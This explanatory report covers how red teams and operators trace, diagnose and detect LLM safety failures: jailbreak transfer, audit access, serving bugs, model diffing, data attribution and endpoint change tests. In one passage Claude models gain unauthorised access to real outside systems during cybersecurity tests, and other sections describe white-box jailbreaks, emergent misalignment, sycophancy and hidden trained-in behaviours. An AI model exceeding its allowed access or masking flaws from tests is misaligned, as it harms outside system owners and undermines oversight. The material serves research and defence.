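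So an outsider who knew the training data might predict roughly how often a model would fail, but would have to test that model to find out which prompts make it fail. Operators may need to red-team each new pre-training run, even if the data is the same. A tester with black-box access often can't tell whether a new version comes from a new pre-training run or only from further post-training, and therefore can't judge how many old findings should still apply. The pattern of failures might reveal this. Using 50 random prompts, Chang and colleagues identified a model's pre-training run from 75 candidates 98% of the time. But they showed this only for models that differed in the order of their post-training examples, a much smaller change than a typical update.

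Despite the gap between 0.984 and 0.811, a strong jailbreak will usually still work on another model from the same recipe, though it may no longer be the strongest. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model from that recipe. Even models with different data and different runs correlate at 0.779, largely because strong templates work on nearly all the models and the plainest requests fail on nearly all of them.

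The experiment also doesn't remove the need for contamination checks. The researchers removed the prompts they found in the safety data, so their results apply only to prompts the models hadn't trained on. Searching the data would still be informative for a prompt that was in it.

The work is a preprint dated October 2026, and every model in it is tiny by current standards. The effect appeared at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but nobody knows whether it holds for models hundreds of times larger. Testing that would take a lot of computing time, since one rerun of the billion-parameter pre-training took about 745 hours of GPU time and the experiment needs several runs per recipe. All the models also come from one family with the same kind of post-training, although the effect was about the same size when the researchers used different safety data for one recipe.

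Another weakness is that WildGuard missed many refusals. Correcting for its errors lowered the average failure rate from 53% to about 28%. The researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. In these labels, models from the same pre-training run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. The difference in uncorrected correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.203 with WildGuard's labels. The effect is probably real in these models, but WildGuard's errors may have made it look larger.

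### What weights would reveal, and what documentation would

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal computations, and train the model further. The second kind, which the paper calls outside-the-box access, gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

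Part of their case against relying on black-box access is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Testers also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the tests can change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw, so testers who see a refusal can't tell whether the flaw is gone.

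The two kinds of access would answer different questions about such a refusal.

| Question | With the weights | With documentation and data |
|---|---|---|
| Was this prompt in the training data? | No direct answer | A search can find it, unless the wording differs too much |
| Do similar prompts still work? | The auditor can compute new attacks from the model's internals | Records of internal tests suggest where to look |
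| Can the model still produce the harmful content? | A little further training may bring it back | The data may contain the harmful material |
| Did a filter or the model refuse? | The auditor can run the model without the filter | Deployment records describe the filter |

White-box attacks can be much more efficient because the auditor can calculate which changes to the input would make the model more likely to comply, instead of guessing. GCG works this way and produces strings of gibberish that hardly any human tester would come up with. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. An auditor who can train the model further can learn whether it is still able to do what it refuses to do.

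Casper and colleagues also describe how an auditor might look for evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose testers worry that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only try examples and report that none showed the problem. An auditor with the weights could check whether the model's internal state differs at all between users who reveal conservative views and users who reveal liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for the flattery. The researchers acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal state are imperfect, and nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly in this way.

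Access to a model's weights doesn't include access to its training data. Casper and colleagues list evaluating training data as possible only with outside-the-box access. Anyone can download DeepSeek's or Meta's open-weight models and attack them with every white-box method, but still can't look up whether a given jailbreak was in the safety training data.

Black-box tests measure fairly directly what most attackers can do today, since most attackers have only black-box access. They are much less useful for diagnosis, because a tester who wants to know why a prompt failed, or whether a small change would make it work, needs information that the outputs don't contain. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it claimed that testing a system's inputs and outputs would always verify its performance better than access to the source code. Casper and colleagues call that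 claim unsubstantiated. They also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a clean result.

### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers worry that wider access would leak their models or trade secrets, and that leaked weights would make misuse easier. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these risks but think secure access arrangements, with precedents in financial auditing and nuclear inspection, could reduce them to about the level companies already accept from their own employees.

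Copyright gives companies another reason not to disclose their training data. Several developers face lawsuits over the text they trained on, and a detailed list of sources could become evidence against them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) names this litigation as an incentive for secrecy about data in general.

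Publishing safety data probably raises further problems. The data contains harmful requests and working jailbreaks, and attackers would learn from it which attacks the developer had and hadn't prepared for. It may also include real users' conversations, which a company can't simply release. These concerns apply much less to letting an auditor search the data under supervision.

### Whether current disclosure would let a tester check one prompt

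For their index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop may be partly due to a harder test, since 55 questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

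Training data was among the weakest areas. Five questions covered the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. Companies averaged 15% on these questions, and eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero. Companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data. IBM scored 100% in both areas, so a company can be open about its data, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and the same openness may not suit a company with a consumer chatbot.

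The question closest to a contamination check was whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and its test sets. No company did so adequately, not even IBM. The question also covered only tests of a model's capabilities, so a company could earn the point without comparing its safety data with a set of jailbreaks.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover all stages of training, including the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

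The required detail is coarse. Companies choose one of three very broad ranges for the amount of each type of data, such as text or images. They name large public datasets, and for material from the web they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. Apart from commercially licensed datasets, they have to name private datasets from third parties only if those are already publicly known. Otherwise they can describe them in general terms. The Commission deliberately left out the specific works and data because the law requires a summary and protects trade secrets. The EU's AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but not whether it trained on any particular piece of content.

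A red team could still learn a little from such a summary. If the list of domains includes a site that hosts jailbreaks, that site's prompts may have been in the training data. If the company reports that it trains on users' conversations, prompts from earlier red-teaming may have been in the data too. The Commission also recommends that companies tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't on the list. A tester who had published jailbreaks on their own website could try asking, but the company is free to decline, and a yes wouldn't show whether it had used a particular prompt. A published test set of a few hundred jailbreaks is so small that the summary would probably cover it only in a general description, if at all.

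So neither the index nor the EU summary would let a tester check whether a particular prompt matches the training data. Someone with access to the data would have to run a search like the eight-token test and report whether it found a match. The operator could do this without publishing the data, but it would probably want to limit the number of searches, since anyone who could run unlimited searches could also find out which books the company had trained on.

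## Tracing a failure to its cause

An operator has most of the access that a black-box tester lacks. Its staff can read the logs, run old versions, run the weights without the filters and search the training data. They still have to work through much the same steps as a programmer debugging ordinary software, and they can get stuck at any step.

### The steps of a diagnosis

Staff first need a case that reproduces the failure reliably, or at least at a known rate. If a jailbreak works only one time in fifty, ten refusals after they switch off a component are almost no evidence that the component mattered. A related prompt that triggers the failure more often may be a better test. Staff also need the exact input the model received, including the system prompt and any stored memory, and usually only the operator's logs contain all of it.

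Next they shorten the input. They delete part of it, run it again, and leave that part out if the failure persists. This may reduce a long conversation to two sentences. In ordinary software, each trial usually gives a clear yes or no. With a language model, deleting a sentence may lower the attack's success rate from 40% to 25%. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of that size takes about 150 attempts with each version of the prompt.

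Then they vary one component at a time and hold the rest fixed. They might send the same prompt with the input filter off, with last month's system prompt, or to a different group of servers. Testing only single changes can miss a cause, so staff have to try some combinations too. Suppose the operator added a filter and retrained the model in the same week, and either change is enough to stop an attack. The attack will still fail if staff only turn off the filter or only restore the old weights, and they will wrongly conclude that neither change matters.

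Testers can find the version where a failure began by testing the middle version in the sequence, discarding the half that the result rules out, and repeating. Four tests can identify one of 16 versions. But if the failure shows up in only 20% of attempts, each test needs many attempts. With 14 attempts per version, a faulty version has about a 4% chance of showing no failures, and the risk of discarding the wrong half at some point in the four tests can be as high as about one in six. Twenty attempts per version reduce that risk to about one in 20. The search also assumes that the failure persisted after it first appeared, so it can point to the wrong version if the failure comes and goes.

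Finally, they apply the fix and check that the failure disappears, then undo the fix and check that it returns. Without the second check, they can't tell whether the fix or some other change made the same day stopped the failure.

| Step | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Get a case that fails at a known rate | Black-box access may be enough; logs show the full input and which server answered |
| Shrink the input | Black-box access, for the parts that the tester controls |
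| Vary one component | Control of the filters, system prompt and routing, and the weights to run the model alone |
| Find where the failure began | Old versions of the weights, prompts, filters and serving software |
| Trace it to training | Training data, intermediate checkpoints and the computing power to retrain |
| Confirm the fix | The ability to apply the change and undo it |

An outsider can therefore do the first two steps, in part, and has to rely on the operator for the others.

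### Three serving bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the cause was three bugs in the software that serves the models, and they overlapped in time.

On 5 August, the router began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At that rate, staff would have had to send about 370 requests to have a 95% chance of at least one being misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared their load increased the misrouted share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%.

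The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users had repeated bad sessions while others saw no problems. If each request independently had a 16% chance of going to a wrong server, a tester who sent ten would have an 83% chance of reaching one at least once. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of testers would reach one all ten times and the rest never would. Ten attempts in one session may therefore give little more evidence about the route than one attempt.

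The second bug began on 25 August, when a faulty setting on some servers made the software occasionally choose tokens that were clearly out of place. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and has since added a test for unexpected characters.

The third bug was harder to trace. Before the software draws a token, it picks out the most probable candidates, and on Google's TPU chips Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. In December 2024 its engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced this to a mismatch in numerical precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault in the approximate method, which returned completely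 wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's engineers eventually reproduced it with a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor but wrong ones on a TPU. They sent that code to the engineers responsible for the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip.

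Anthropic confirmed this bug only on Claude Haiku 3.5. It also reversed the change on Opus 3, because users' complaints were consistent with the bug. It did the same on Sonnet 4, where its engineers suspected the bug but could not reproduce it "after extensive investigation". Reversing the change was sensible, but it did not establish whether Sonnet 4 ever had the bug.

Anthropic's tests missed these failures partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. The company admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often didn't have the input that had caused a failure. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routine load change.

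### Three product changes in spring 2026

The next spring Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that kept the default |
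| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left idle for over an hour |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using the new prompt |

A user of Opus 4.6 could have been affected by the first two changes at once on 1 April, by none on 12 April, and by only the third on 18 April. Together, the changes looked like a general, erratic decline. Users who called the models through the API had none of these problems, so a test through the API would have missed them.

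Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting to make the program respond faster, and explained the change to users in the product. The deletion of reasoning went wrong by mistake. Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again at every later turn. The model therefore no longer had access to its reasons for earlier edits, and it began to repeat itself.

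The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, which doesn't happen in a short test. Anthropic's servers were also running an unrelated experiment for staff but not for users, and a change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

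The new instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations after each removal. On one evaluation, this instruction had lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it.

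A 3% drop is hard to measure because detecting a fall in success from, say, 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks per version, by the formula for comparing two proportions. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluation or a margin of error, and engineers who run many evaluations will sometimes see a small drop by chance. The matching result on a second model makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so deleting the same instruction from a different prompt might have had no effect.

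### What carries over to red teaming

These were quality failures rather than red-team findings, and neither account reports whether the faults changed how often the models refused harmful requests. But a jailbreak passes through the same router, system prompt and serving software as any other request, so similar faults could make an attack start or stop working.

In both cases the users were right, and the staff couldn't reproduce the problem at first because of how they were testing. An operator who can't reproduce a reported jailbreak should therefore check whether its test used the same product, server group, settings and session length before doubting the tester.

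Diagnosing a jailbreak is probably harder, though. Anthropic had weeks of complaints from many customers, but the only evidence of a jailbreak may be one tester's transcript. The operator may also block the attack before anyone works out why it succeeded.

### Rival causes of one observation

A tester's attack that worked before could now fail for at least six reasons, which would lead to different results in further tests.

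| Cause | What it predicts | Access needed to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | With more attempts, the attack succeeds at about its old rate | Black-box access and enough attempts |
| A different judge | The old replies also get lower scores from the new judge | The saved replies and both judges |
| A new filter | The current weights still comply when the filter is off | Filter logs, or a way to run the model without the filter |
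| New weights | The old checkpoint complies and the new one refuses, with everything else the same | Both checkpoints |
| Memory | The attack works on a fresh account but not on the used one | A second account for a first test; the stored memory for proof |
| Routing | Successes cluster by session, host or region | Many separate sessions for a first test; routing logs for proof |

It makes sense to run the easiest tests first. Rescoring old replies needs no access to the system, and repeating the attack takes little effort. Black-box tests can also hint at the other causes. For instance, a filter may return the same stock message every time, and new weights tend to change many answers unrelated to the attack. But a rewritten system prompt can also change unrelated answers, so an outsider can rarely tell it from new weights.

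Two causes can also produce the same results. Suppose an attack fails in all 40 attempts on a tester's old account but succeeds in eight of 40 on fresh accounts. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200. The old account's memory would explain the gap, but so would sticky routing, if all 40 attempts on that account went to the same server. The tester can delete the memory and try again. If the attack works at once, memory was probably the cause. If it still fails, either the deletion was incomplete or routing was the cause, and only the operator can check which.

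### Comparing two versions of a model

When staff have traced a failure to the step between two checkpoints, they can compare the checkpoints directly. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

The simplest way to find what changed between two versions of a model is to compare their replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to both versions, had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed, and grouped the recurring differences. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this revealed undocumented changes in style, including an increase in the share of replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9% in the newer version.

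The method can find only what appears in the replies. Kempf and colleagues also tested it on a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of the two methods they compared found the assumption, because it could affect the answers to only a few of the prompts. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. The method trains a small network, called a crosscoder, on both models' activations. The crosscoder picks out features, or recurring patterns of activation, and shows which occur in only one model. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, this method found a mechanism for refusing requests about copyrighted material. If copyright refusals had changed between two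 versions of a model, staff could start by looking at a feature like that.

A feature that differs between two models may have nothing to do with the failure. Researchers can test this by steering the model, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used steering to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it harmful in unrelated areas too. They found that fine-tuning had strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation across four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in healthy models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. An effect in both directions is good evidence that these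 features help control the behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activates the features and found many stories about villains and domination. That link is only a correlation, as Nautiyal notes in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026). It doesn't show that the models would have behaved better without those stories in their training data.

Internal access doesn't always help an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various tools for finding hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The best tools needed only black-box access, and those that read the models' activations did worse. Average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. These tests measure discovery, which is harder than tracing a failure when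 the investigator already has a failing prompt and two checkpoints.

### Replaying a long failure from the middle

An agent can fail after many hours of work, so rerunning the whole session to test each hypothesis would be slow. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly left connected to the internet. To investigate three of these incidents, Anthropic cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited one thing, and let the model continue from there many times.

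One experiment added a reminder of which systems were within the scope of the task. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder, and never without a reminder. The reminder evidently became less effective as the model continued working.

In another experiment, Anthropic made it clearer that the model was dealing with real systems. At one point in the transcript, this change raised the share of replays in which the model's written reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Anthropic's first account of the incidents had relied on the models' written reasoning, which mostly described the environment as a simulation. The company later withdrew its strong claims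 about what the models had believed. Investigators can use a model's explanation of its own failure as a lead, but they have to test it.

Replays also have limits. An edited transcript may not reflect how the real environment would behave, and the model may keep misbehaving because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. Other language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

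Anthropic also tried to trace the model's biased reading of the evidence by examining production models back to Claude 4, checkpoints from partway through training, and the training data. It could not identify a single root cause. Newer models showed less of the bias, and additional alignment training reduced it in an experiment, but the company still can't explain why it was so severe in Mythos 5. Even an operator with full access may therefore be able to reduce a failure without finding its cause.

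### Tracing a habit to its reward

OpenAI was more successful at tracing a harmless failure. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found the cause.

Staff first checked the logs, where an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. They then took replies that the models had written during training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that personality as with it, which suggests that it had spread from there. Some of the models' replies then became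 training data for later models, which probably reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding product, to suppress the model's mentions of goblins. Someone testing GPT-5.5 in Codex would see fewer of these mentions, even though their cause remained in the model's weights.

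Most red-team failures have no marker as easy to search for as the word "goblin", so tracing them to particular training examples takes a method that can rank the examples by their effect.

### Ranking training examples

The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

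`influence of z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)`

Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on example z changes as its weights change, and ∇φ does the same for the behaviour under investigation. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. Roughly, an example gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that increases the behaviour.

Influence functions are slow to compute on a model with billions of weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tries to avoid this by working with activations. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 training examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, and the fastest alternative took 57. That alternative only checks how closely an example's activations match the direction associated with a trait such as malice. Kowal and colleagues also warn that influence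 functions tend to pick out examples with similar wording to the test prompt, when the investigator usually wants examples with similar meaning.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied the activation approach to a real safety failure in OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. The 7-billion-parameter version complied with about 7.6% of harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but almost always refused the same requests without one. An earlier checkpoint refused both, so the failure began in the next training stage, which used 378,341 pairs of replies with one reply in each pair marked as better.

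They took a compliant and a refusing reply to the same request, ran both through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations. Averaged over 150 requests, this gave a direction v for the failure. For each training pair d, they subtracted the activations of the worse reply from those of the better one to get v_d. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

`score(d) = (v · v_d) / (|v| × |v_d|)`

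In many of the top-scoring pairs, another language model had marked a harmful reply as better than a refusal, which nobody had intended. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-scoring pairs and retrained the model, and did the same with three other rankings. The table gives the rate of harmful replies after each retraining.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
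|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Gradients, a relative of influence functions | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| A language model that rates harmfulness | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The activation method was the cheapest and gave the lowest rate overall, a 63% reduction, but only after 30,000 removals. With 3,000, it was the worst of the three methods other than the random baseline. The costs cover only the ranking, and each percentage in the table required another full run of that training stage. The random row ranges from 6.7% to 8.2%. The published margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between retraining runs, so gaps of about a point between methods may mean little.

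Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs, so that the refusal counted as better, cut the harmful rate by 78%, to 1.7%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut it to 5.0%, so the ranking doesn't account for the whole drop. The swaps also lowered the model's score on a maths test from 72.5% to about 68%.

Xiao and Aranguri tested one failure in one model family because they knew of no other recent, competitive open models whose developers release both the training data and the intermediate checkpoints. Only the operator of a closed model could run the same procedure on it.

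### When no example is to blame

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ranking method on a different failure, in which OLMo 3 7B gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The failure rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on preference pairs and then stayed level, so comparing checkpoints again identified the stage where the problem arose. But the ranking method didn't work, as removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had only a weak effect.

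The data showed no obvious cause. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. The cause was apparently which models had written the replies. In about half the pairs, the reply labeled better came from a large model and the one labeled worse came from a small model, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

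The researchers could therefore identify the training stage and the source of the data, and change the outcome, but they had no short list of bad examples to delete. An operator who removes the most suspicious examples after a red-team report and sees little improvement may have the same problem.

### How often attribution goes wrong

An attribution method always produces a ranking, but the ranking may be wrong. To check some of these methods, Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to answer one nonsense word with another, and extra reward for some of its replies early in training reinforced the habit. A good method should rank those replies first.

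Several standard methods mostly found the training steps at which the model was learning something. About 38% to 42% of the replies they picked out were correct, compared with about 9% by chance. But a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked each step by the size of its gradient, roughly how strongly it pushed on the weights, scored 39% to 42% and matched or beat the best real method in two of three training runs. Among replies from the steps where the model was learning, neither the methods nor the control did noticeably better than chance.

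Nautiyal then scored individual replies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.624 on one of the trained models. When the same model wrote a fresh set of replies, the score fell to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. An operator who ran the test only once could have reported either result.

The study has a single author and uses a small model with an artificial habit, so its error rates may not apply to a commercial system. Removing data and retraining gave much clearer results. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded replies lowered the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random replies had no effect in any of them.

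## Detecting a changed system from the outside

An outsider who can't trace a failure may still be able to tell whether the system has changed since an attack worked. The usual method is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts at two times, or to two endpoints, and calculates how likely the difference between the two sets of answers would be if both came from the same probability distribution. If that is very unlikely, the tester concludes that something differs.

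A test for whether a system has changed has a power, the chance that it detects a real change, and a false-alarm rate, how often it reports a change when there was none. Testers often set the false-alarm rate at 5%. A test whose power is also 5% is worthless, because it reports a change equally often whether or not the system changed.

### Why exact comparison fails

A different answer to a repeated prompt doesn't by itself show that the system has changed. Two answers picked at random from the Feynman experiment would differ at least 92% of the time, even though the server hadn't changed and the temperature was 0.

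A test that counts exact matches can fail on a small sample, which may contain no two identical answers even if one model wrote them all. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256²⁵⁰ possible 250-token answers. Higher temperatures make matches even rarer, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin explain in *Model Equality Testing* (2024).

### Counting partial matches

Model equality testing, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, counts partial matches instead. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

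`MMD = average k(A, A′) + average k(B, B′) − 2 × average k(A, B)`

A and A′ are two answers from the first sample, and B and B′ are two from the second. Suppose two March answers agree at 12 positions on average, two May answers agree at 14, and a March answer and a May answer agree at 9. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

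To find out whether an MMD of 8 is unusually large, the tester can pool all the answers and then, perhaps 1,000 times, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 8 or more, the tester counts this as a change. This is a permutation test, and several of the other methods use one too.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting that the researchers had quantized or watermarked an open-weight model. (A watermark slightly biases which words a model uses so that software can recognise its text later.) The test was much worse at detecting rounding from 32 bits to 16. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

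In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at two levels of precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31. No test cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The researchers disclose that one of them co-founded Together AI and say that nobody there saw the results before publication.

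Other studies found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large if they ran on different serving software. In another audit, the test flagged a Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

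### Tracking log probabilities

Some operators return, with each token of text, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely candidates, called log probabilities. A shift in a token's probability from 60% to 58% is very hard to see in a few sampled answers, but the log probabilities show it directly.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" several times and ask for one token in return. They average the log probability of each candidate token, because batching and rounding make the values fluctuate from one request to the next. The statistic is the average gap between the two dates:

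`S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i(March) − ā_i(May)|`

Here ā_i is the average log probability of token i, and n is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test again checks whether S is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small open-weight models and compared their method with two others. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, with 0.5 being chance. The costs are calculated for one test an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

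| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clear advantage is cost. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less. In one small model, a step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a step of LoRA.

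The same researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that OpenAI's weights stayed the same. But the test would miss a new filter that reacts only to harmful requests, because its prompt was "x".

Nobody confirmed any of the 37. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Most endpoints also don't return the necessary log probabilities. On OpenRouter, only 23% of reachable endpoints did.

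### When the endpoint returns only text

Without log probabilities, a tester can look for changes using prompts for which the top two candidates for the next token are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, a small change to the weights usually has no visible effect, because the same token still scores highest. With a near tie, though, the output alternates between the two tokens when the prompt is repeated, and even a tiny change to the weights may make one of them appear every time.

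*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called B3IT. It sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline. Each later check samples five prompts three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the baseline.

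One prompt isn't enough to detect a change. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, which looks just like a change. This will happen on all five prompts at once only about one time in 1,000.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year, again with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest competing method that used only text cost $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Suitable prompts were easy to find on most systems, and between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one. These prompts exist largely because of rounding and batching, so B3IT makes use of the same numerical noise that spoils exact comparison.

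In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, made on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one.

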